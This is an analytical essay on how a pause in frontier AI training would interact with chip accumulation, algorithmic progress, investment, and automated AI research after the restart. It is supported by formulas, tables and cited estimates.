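The factor of 145 almost certainly overstates today's gap, because companies now disclose little about their training runs. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would use around 5×10²⁷ operations, and the chips sold by the middle of that year could support a run about 15 times as large.

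On AI Impacts' scale, a factor of 15 is an overhang of 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas a year of growth in the fleet adds only 0.4. But most of the existing gap isn't available to any one developer, because the chips have different owners, are spread across many places and are already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

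Developers can close part of the gap between the chip fleet and the biggest training run by giving a larger share of their own chips to one run. Training runs have been growing faster than the fleet partly for this reason, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought the practice could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two. Without a pause, the gap halves each year. During a pause on training, it widens because the fleet keeps growing while the biggest run stays the same size.

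The chips that accumulate during a pause could allow a very large first run after the restart, but not necessarily an immediate return to the old trend. After a twelve-month pause, returning to the trend would take a run five times as large as the last one, but the largest site would have grown only about threefold. A developer would have to make up the difference with a longer run, better use of its chips or several sites at once.

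### Pausing while compute grows fast or slowly

A pause of a given length lets much more compute accumulate at some times than at others. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for six months without large training runs, the total computing power of new chips sold was growing roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, quarterly sales of computing power would have been about 2.4 times as large by the end of the six months, compared with 1.6 times at the present rate.

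Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has already slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. On the other hand, Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* that shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. Cost is a better reason to expect a slowdown. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers can no longer take chips from other users, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require that spending to more than double every year.

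Suppose spending on chips levelled off now and a pause on capability research began three years later. The stock of chips would then be growing by about 44 percent a year. More chips would accumulate during a twelve-month pause than during one that began today, but the stock would multiply by only 1.4 instead of 2.5. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, research would restart about 1.2 times as fast as before the pause, instead of 1.6 times.

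More of the delay would also remain after catch-up. In Gan's formula, with an 18-month takeoff and a pause at its start, the residual delay is about nine months if compute grows 44 percent a year and 6.7 months if it grows at today's rate. For a pause at month 15, the difference is only about half a month.

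## Algorithmic ideas and experience during a pause

Researchers can keep improving their methods during a pause even if large training runs are banned. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. If a new method halves that requirement, a developer can train with its existing chips as if it had twice as many. A year of new methods could therefore help a developer as much at the restart as a year of chip deliveries, provided researchers can find the methods without large runs and don't use them until the pause ends.

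### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects the main estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is about threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with an interval from about 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold as its main result. Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

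Some of the more extreme estimates measure something different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model already has falls 16- to 60-fold a year, but the models that need less compute may have learned from stronger ones. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only a 1.6-fold gain a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

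The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from limited data, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) noted in October 2026 that estimates still differed by a factor of ten. Tadepalli found this spread to be the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people.

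How fast methods improve matters a lot for a pause. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year; an earlier estimate was 3.3-fold. If methods improved tenfold during a twelve-month pause and nobody used the improvements, the gain from the new methods would be three to four times the gain from the new chips. If methods improved only 1.6-fold, their gain would be smaller than the gain from the chips.

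### Experiments without large runs

Most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments rather than to the final training runs for the models it releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. A pause that stopped only final runs would leave researchers with nearly all their usual resources, although a low threshold would also stop some of the larger experiments.

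Algorithms for training small models can also improve a great deal. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Few proposals for a pause would forbid training at that scale.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues makes experiments the only source of better algorithms. Its central equation is

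dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can only keep improving at a steady rate if E keeps growing. Their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E, usually within months.

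Because the time horizon depends on effective compute, A times the training compute C, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. From the Llama and Qwen models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If C and E grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to them, which is how they arrive at a four-year delay for month-long tasks on OpenAI's spending plans.

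When Whitfill and colleagues include the slight flattening at the top of their Llama and Qwen results, the projected delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers changes the projection much less: halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

In the main version of the model, algorithms do not improve without experiments, however many people or AI systems are working on them. This excludes a software-only singularity. It also excludes the possibility that researchers build up a stock of ideas with pen and paper while their chips are off. Only the total compute for experiments matters, so individual experiments can be small.

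In this model, a pause that stops only large training runs causes no lasting delay, unlike one that also stops experiments. After a twelve-month pause, algorithms are as good as they would have been without it, and the chips are already available. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 3.5-fold over that year, the first large run afterwards has 14 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause, which equals a year's normal growth. Developers are back on their original path as soon as that run finishes.

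### Ideas that only work at scale

The result changes if researchers need large runs to find good ideas or to benefit from them. The best evidence that they do comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to experimentally reproduce the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

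First they changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer on which today's language models are built, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for the improvements they couldn't test, the total reduction at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

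Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolate that at 2023 training budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data make up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from developers applying these two at larger scales.

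*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, calculates how quickly training efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 if training runs had not grown. With runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubles every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year), compared with about every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year) when compute grows as it did. Most of the slower progress comes from the Transformer, so a period without a comparable invention would bring much less progress.

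This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the precise figures suggest. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating from them across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier looked for this kind of scale dependence in data on published models and found it negligible.

The experiments also leave out two important sources of recent progress: better data and post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. A ban on training runs larger than any before would therefore not have prevented GPT-5. But post-training may also depend on scale, because developers can reward a model for succeeding at a task only if it sometimes succeeds.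 Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no conclusive evidence.

### Finding an idea and proving it

Researchers also learn from large runs which of their ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones. During a pause on large runs, researchers could therefore collect many promising methods without knowing which ones to use.

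Two formulas from Cunningham and colleagues help show why this matters. The first is the usual one, in which capability C (here an index, not compute) is the quality of algorithms A times training compute T:

C = A × T

The second is a deliberately extreme version of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T. Developers need larger runs to benefit from them.

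Suppose A and T both start at 1, and a rule then forbids larger runs for a year. During that year, chips quadruple and research improves algorithms by a factor of 3.5. Under the first formula, developers use the new algorithms in runs of the permitted size, so capability rises to 3.5 during the pause, and the stored chips raise it to 14 at the restart. Under the second, capability stays at 1 during the pause and rises to 14 at the restart.

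Scale dependence can thus make the jump after a pause bigger if researchers find the right methods without large runs. If they can't, A is still 1 at the restart, so capability rises only to 4 and the remaining gains come after new experiments.

According to Forethought, a method that saves a factor of three if discovered today might save a factor of 100 if discovered later, when runs are much larger. The increase would be smaller after a pause short enough to leave runs only a few times larger. In the small runs that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose 30-fold. At that rate, a similar method's advantage would grow about 1.8-fold in a run four times as large.

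Thinking of a method is easier than showing that it works at scale, so a pause on large runs would probably leave developers with many half-tested ideas and few proven ones. After the restart, they would need some time to find out which ones work, and they would be out of practice at large runs. They might also overestimate the combined savings from ideas they had tested separately. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from individual changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but together the changes saved only a factor of 7.9.

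### Whether limits make researchers more inventive

A limit on compute could also change what researchers look for. Some critics of such limits argue that developers now neglect radical ways of saving compute because they can count on getting more of it. A limit would give them a reason to look for these methods. If some of the methods also worked in large runs, developers could have more capable AI after the limit ended than they would have had without it.

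A limit on the size of training runs could plausibly encourage developers to try new methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a risky new method costs more to try in a larger run, so the richest developers may prefer proven ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that existing methods may work best in large runs because that is what developers were planning. If the limit lasted, researchers might learn to make much better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

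Methods developed under a compute limit may not work at larger scales. Developers with plenty of compute already have strong reasons to look for methods that save compute in large runs, so a limit mainly adds a reason to look for methods that work only in small runs. Forethought gives the example of filtering training data, which one study found to help when compute is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful.

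A developer that expected to resume large training runs in twelve months would do better to prepare for them than to perfect small models. A temporary pause therefore gives developers little reason to change direction, and the argument applies mainly to limits they expect to last for years.

### What Chinese developers' progress shows

American export controls restrict Chinese AI companies' access to advanced chips, so these companies are a partial test of whether researchers short of compute become inventive enough to make up for it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If scarcity made researchers that inventive, these companies should be close to the frontier despite having less compute.

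Chinese models are fairly close to American ones, trailing by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The gap has recently been at the lower end. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were four months behind on average between January and May 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

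A single release can quickly change how large a lead appears. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Amodei estimated China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

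If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, a rough calculation puts a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute about ten and a half months behind. To lag by only four to seven months, the developer would have to be inventive enough to get two to four times as much out of each chip. If algorithms improve faster than the 3.5-fold a year assumed here, the expected lag is shorter and the developer needs less of an advantage in methods.

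Copying could account for all of that. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks the patchy evidence weakly suggests that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold. Developers can also imitate a model's methods without access to the model. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months.

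The timing of the gaps also suggests copying. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Chinese researchers have developed their own ways to save computing resources, including DeepSeek's methods for using less memory and making reinforcement learning more efficient. But most major innovations, such as Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from companies with abundant compute.

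China's experience therefore gives little support to the claim that scarcity produces better methods overall. It is also a poor guide to a worldwide pause, because Chinese developers can still train larger models than their last ones and learn from doing so. They can also copy the leading companies, which would no longer be showing others what works if they all stopped.

The case is more informative about a pause by American companies alone. Their rivals would lose new models to learn from, but could still copy the ones already released and any research the paused companies published.

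### Which pauses leave ideas unused

A stock of ideas builds up only if researchers can find better methods but are not yet allowed to use them. The table gives figures for the example above, in which compute quadruples during a twelve-month pause and a normal year of research makes algorithms 3.5 times as good. Each is a multiple of effective compute, and the last column includes the stored chips.

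| What the pause stops | How new methods work | Gain during the pause | Further gain at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only runs larger than before | At any scale | 3.5× | 4× |
| Only runs larger than before | Only at scale, but small tests reveal them | none | 14× |
| Only runs larger than before | Only at scale, and only large runs reveal them | none | 4× |
| All new frontier models, but not experiments | At any scale | none | 14× |
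| All new frontier models and all experiments | At any scale | none | 4× |

A ban on new frontier models that still allows experiments and publication is the most likely to leave a large stock of unused methods. It stops developers from using even the methods that work at every scale, while researchers keep most of the compute they need to find more. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, the 14-fold figure is an upper estimate for this case, because some methods would fail at scale and others would need large training runs to prove them. At Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, the same calculation gives 40-fold.

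A cap on the size of training runs leaves fewer ideas unused, since developers apply many of them straight away, but this also makes AI more capable during the pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as methods improved, or developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models without exceeding it. Methods improve more slowly in small runs (scale dependence), which makes that problem less urgent.

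A pause that also stops experiments leaves the smallest stock of unused ideas, mainly theory and untested proposals. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs. A lasting slowdown in compute growth, like the one Whitfill and colleagues studied, leaves hardly any unused ideas because developers use each method as soon as it works.

Publication affects who has algorithmic ideas more than how many there are. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. If researchers kept publishing during a year-long pause, most developers would restart with much the same ideas, and the companies with the most chips would gain the most from them.

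## Investment, staff and demand for chips during a pause

Chips and ideas accumulate during a pause only if someone keeps paying for them, as most of the calculations so far assume. But much of today's spending is a bet on better models, so a ban on developing them would give investors, researchers and chipmakers a reason to change their plans.

### Why money and people might leave

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than catch up. Heninger relies partly on historical evidence, but also gives reasons why the inputs to AI development might stop growing.

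New technologies often lose money at first, so companies depend on investors who expect future success. Even a temporary ban would lower those expectations, and venture capital would quickly move elsewhere. Investors would reasonably doubt that the ban was temporary, because governments find it easier to pass a restriction than to repeal one. When the ban came up for renewal, the coalition that won it would still exist, while the industry opposing it would have less money and influence.

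Staff would leave more slowly than money but take longer to return. If people expected the ban to last more than a few years, students would choose other fields and some researchers would change careers.

Demand for chips would also fall. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs, the kind of processor that Nvidia sells, and the only market for Google's TPUs. Heninger therefore expects both to improve more slowly under a ban.

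Staff losses would have to be large to cancel the effect of new chips. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where compute and researchers count equally, a developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold during a pause would have to lose 60 percent of its researchers to restart at its old speed. A loss that large is hard to imagine during a one-year pause but easier to imagine during a five-year one.

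A paused company can also give its researchers other work. *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks in November 2026, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. These people still work at the company and could return to their old teams quickly. The delay is too short to show whether they would stay through a long pause.

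### What existing models can pay for

Developers could keep selling existing models during a pause on frontier training, and these sales now bring in a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, which left about $4 billion for salaries and other costs.

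Anthropic only recently began to earn more than it spends on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned 67 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A pause a year earlier would have come when Anthropic still needed investors to pay for its compute.

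Sales could even grow during a pause, as more businesses adopted existing models and engineers made them cheaper to run. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A rule that reserved all compute for serving customers would not stop this kind of work.

Anthropic has agreed to buy far more compute than its current sales could pay for. Tully puts these deals at $630 billion, and the company can't cancel about $441 billion of that. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the commitments it can't cancel equal about six and a half years of revenue.

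Customers have promised much less in return. Most pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. In June, their contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Some already doubt that they are getting their money's worth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported AI cost savings below 10 percent.

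If Anthropic could no longer pay for the chips it uses, the cloud companies that own most of them would look for other customers, and a rival might use them to train models after the pause. But long contracts don't secure the next round of chip orders.

New chip orders depend more on revenue growth. The data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030, or five to seven times the third-quarter rate. Before the company's stock market listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* noted that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times July's annualised revenue. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could remain profitable but still be unable to raise money on terms close to these.

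Revenue from existing models could probably pay for much of the present fleet of chips, but not for a fleet that grows 2.5-fold every year. Investors would fund that growth only if they expected much better models after the pause or much wider use of the ones already on sale.

A developer's revenue during a pause would also depend on whether its rivals paused. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models falling behind rivals' models in practical quality. If every developer paused, customers would have less reason to switch, but if only American companies paused, any comparable models that Chinese developers released for free download would push prices down.

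### How quickly expectations changed in autumn 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to invest $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, unless someone seriously slows AI development.

Investors had already become nervous without any pause. In late October, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13 percent in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. It was the worst trading day in the company's history (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent the same day. Weak results elsewhere in both businesses contributed, including slower growth in Google's search revenue,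 so concern about AI was not the only cause. But the falls show how quickly investors can change their minds, and a ban on frontier development would surprise them much more than a disappointing quarter.

Spending plans change more slowly than share prices. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent in July after it raised its 2026 spending forecast by $15 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. In October the company kept the higher forecast and still expected a significant increase in 2027. It also had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned 2026 capital spending.

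However, the biggest spenders are now less able to ignore investors. Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July that spending plans could threaten credit quality at six large companies. A company that borrows to build data centres has to convince lenders that the data centres will be profitable, which would be harder during a pause.

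Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the company announced a training delay. Investors may see a pause as a sign that AI is powerful and therefore valuable, whereas Heninger expects them to conclude that AI won't be the next big thing. But the delay was short and Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long, industry-wide ban.

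### Serving customers or leaving chips idle

About four fifths of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. If a pause moved all of that compute to inference, the company could serve roughly five times as many requests. Microsoft said in October that demand still exceeded supply, but a fivefold increase in supply would probably force Anthropic to cut its prices. Its revenue would stay the same if it sold five times as much at prices 80 percent lower.

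The effect on the whole market would be smaller, because the five frontier developers with the most AI compute have less than half of the world's working supply. If they all spent four fifths of their compute on research and everyone else used theirs to serve customers, a pause would move at most 40 percent of the world's compute to inference. The supply available to customers would rise by at most two thirds, about as much as the chip stock normally grows in seven months.

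Lower prices would make new data centres less attractive for a while, so a pause could reduce chip orders even if every existing chip kept earning money. Orders would recover sooner if demand for existing models kept growing quickly.

A pause would be harder on developers if it left their chips idle, because they would still owe rent on them. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 suggest that it could have afforded to turn off its research chips, since sales covered their cost, but that it could not have lasted long if it had also stopped serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks an international pause without preparation might require each country to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a time. If governments prepared by having chips modified to run only inference, more of the chips could stay on and bring in revenue.

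A general shutdown would probably stop new chip orders quickly, so by the earlier estimates compute would grow 1.4-fold over twelve months instead of 2.5-fold. But developers could use idle chips as soon as the pause ended, whereas they would first have to take back any chips that customers were using.

Suppose a developer used four fifths of its chips for research both before and after a shutdown. If it had 1.4 times as many chips afterwards, its research would use 1.12 times as many chips as it originally owned. If it instead spent the pause serving customers and its fleet grew to 2.5 times the original size, it would need to return about 45 percent of its chips to research to match that. With a smaller share, research would restart more slowly than after the shutdown, despite the larger fleet.

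### An early pause compared with one in late 2026

The companies with the largest data centres spent $97 billion on capital investment in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Revenue from language models grew from almost nothing in early 2021 to an annual rate of about $100 billion at Anthropic and OpenAI by July 2026 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, 2026).

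A pause in 2021 could have ruined companies developing language models, because they had almost nothing to sell. But it would have done little to slow chip production, since most buyers wanted chips for other things. When the pause ended, developers would have had better hardware but less money and fewer experienced staff.

In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, so developers can now earn money without releasing new models. But AI also now dominates demand for advanced chips, and chipmakers would have few other buyers if developers cut their orders. Heninger's argument about expectations is therefore stronger for an early pause, while the argument about chip demand is stronger for a pause today.

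In a severe case, a pause would cut spending on chips by 80 percent once six months of existing orders had arrived. Total capital spending in 2023 was about that far below its 2026 level. If chips kept getting more cost-effective at the usual rate, the stock would grow 1.5-fold over 12 months and 2.1-fold over 36 months, instead of 2.5-fold and 15.6-fold.

In Gan's formula, a twelve-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would then leave a residual delay of 9.5 months instead of 6.7, if chip growth returned to today's rate immediately after the pause. If the same pause began at month 15, the delay would be 11.5 months instead of 10.9. In both cases, research would restart at about 1.2 times its pre-pause speed instead of 1.6 times. For a late pause, a collapse in investment would therefore reduce the speed-up at the restart much more than it would delay the final milestone.

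Spending is unlikely to fall that far while existing models earn so much, but its growth may slow even without a pause. In Vanguard's chart, the analysts forecast spending of $1.1 to $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. Flat spending may therefore be a better baseline than today's growth for judging the effect of a long pause that starts in 2027.

### How long investors expect the pause to last

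Investors who were sure a pause would end in twelve months would have good reason to keep building data centres, because many would open just as developers wanted more compute for training. Governments might also pay for capacity, whatever investors expected, if they wanted it for defence or feared that an agreement would collapse.

Investors who expected a pause to last three years would do better to delay buying chips, unless they could sell enough inference in the meantime. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, so a server bought at the start of such a pause would be halfway through its useful life at the restart. If chips kept getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same money would buy 2.2 times as much compute by the end of the pause. If the end date were known, many buyers would therefore hold their orders until the last year or so, as far as factories could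 fill them.

Investors would base their decisions on how long they expected a pause to last, whatever its official length. If they thought regulators had an even chance of renewing a one-year pause each time it expired, they would expect it to last two years on average, and some would hold back orders from the start. If a pause had no end date, investors would have to justify new data centres mainly by the potential revenue from existing models.

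Companies would probably accumulate the most chips during a pause that regulators kept extending but investors always expected to end soon, because companies would keep ordering chips for the restart. If investors believed the pause was permanent, companies would order far fewer, and developers would have fewer spare chips if it ended unexpectedly.

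## Automated researchers restarting after a late pause

By the time of a late pause, AI systems do most of the research, so the chips that arrive during the pause also provide extra automated researchers when work resumes. If those researchers make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run even more of them.

### How chips become researchers

The supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI's inference chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A model generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person eight hours. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. Leading developers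 now employ thousands of human researchers.

Better algorithms strengthen this workforce in two ways. Some reduce the computation a model needs for each step of its work, so the same chips can run more copies. Others produce a more capable model, so each copy is a better researcher. Developers can use the first kind almost immediately, but they have to train a new model to benefit from the second.

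Some of these improvements could come during the pause itself, as engineers kept making existing models cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. Suppose that during a twelve-month pause, better software only cut the computation per task to a third, while the number of chips grew 2.5-fold. Developers could then run 7.5 times as many AI researchers at the restart. After an early pause, the same engineering would mainly have lowered prices for customers.

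### When software progress feeds itself

More AI researchers don't guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas get harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the research workforce. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

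The equation for algorithmic progress from the earlier section on ideas gives the same condition:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research labour instead of compute for experiments. With full automation and fixed chips, E is proportional to software quality A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ > β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β > 1.

Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide, and two extend below 1, one to 0.38.

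Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The tenfold figure is less robust than the finding that *r* is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If *r* is the same but λ is only 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 91 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup takes about 44 months. Software would have to become about 15 million times as efficient, compared with a few hundred times in the original calculation, and it might reach its limits first.

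The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. They come from years when developers were getting much more compute, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed larger training runs. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better tools for AI agents, and including them would raise *r*.

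In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how far such an acceleration could go. They assume that *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls as software approaches its limits, which are 6 to 16 factors of ten away. They also assume that replacing human researchers with AI initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They give about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their inputs are largely guesses, but the result suggests that an acceleration could be very large and still end.

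### A restart with 2.5 times as many chips

If the number of chips keeps doubling every nine months, as it does today, a developer has about 2.5 times as many (2^(12/9)) after a twelve-month pause. Research then restarts at about 2.5 times its pre-pause speed if speed is proportional to compute, and at about 1.6 times if it is proportional to the square root of compute.

Extra compute speeds up software progress more when AI systems do the research than when people do. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, 2.5 times as much compute makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If AI systems do all of it, the new chips also provide 2.5 times as much labour, so progress is 2.5 times as fast. Duplicated work would reduce this speed-up.

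The table includes the feedback and shows how long software takes to become 16 times as efficient after the restart, and how fast research is by then compared with just before the pause. The calculation assumes full automation and a first doubling of efficiency that would have taken 4.5 months on the old chips. It also holds the number of chips constant after the restart to isolate the effect of better software.

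| Value of *r* | Square root: time to 16-fold | Square root: pace by then | Proportional: time to 16-fold | Proportional: pace by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.4 months | 0.9× | 11.8 months | 0.8× |
| 1.0 | 11.3 months | 1.6× | 7.1 months | 2.5× |
| 1.4 | 9.8 months | 2.4× | 5.4 months | 5.6× |
| 1.9 | 9.0 months | 3.1× | 4.7 months | 9.4× |

The stored chips shorten every doubling by the same factor, whatever the value of *r*. In the proportional case, the first doubling takes about 1.8 months instead of 4.5. If *r* is 1.4, doublings keep getting shorter, and the fourth takes one month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and research eventually becomes slower than it was before the pause, even with 2.5 times as many chips.

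A regulator could learn little from the first few weeks after a restart about whether the acceleration would last, because progress would be much faster than before the pause either way.

Feedback also makes the stored chips matter more on any given date. With *r* at 1.4 and speed proportional to compute, the larger fleet makes software 16 times as efficient in 5.4 months. The old number of chips would have made it about 2.4 times as efficient in the same time. At any given level of software, the larger fleet makes progress only 2.5 times as fast as the old one would have. The rest of the difference arises because the developer reaches the faster stages sooner.

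### Whether experiments limit automated researchers

These calculations assume that automated researchers can keep making progress with a fixed number of chips. The main objection is that the researchers need chips to test their ideas. If every useful idea requires a large experiment, a million more automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

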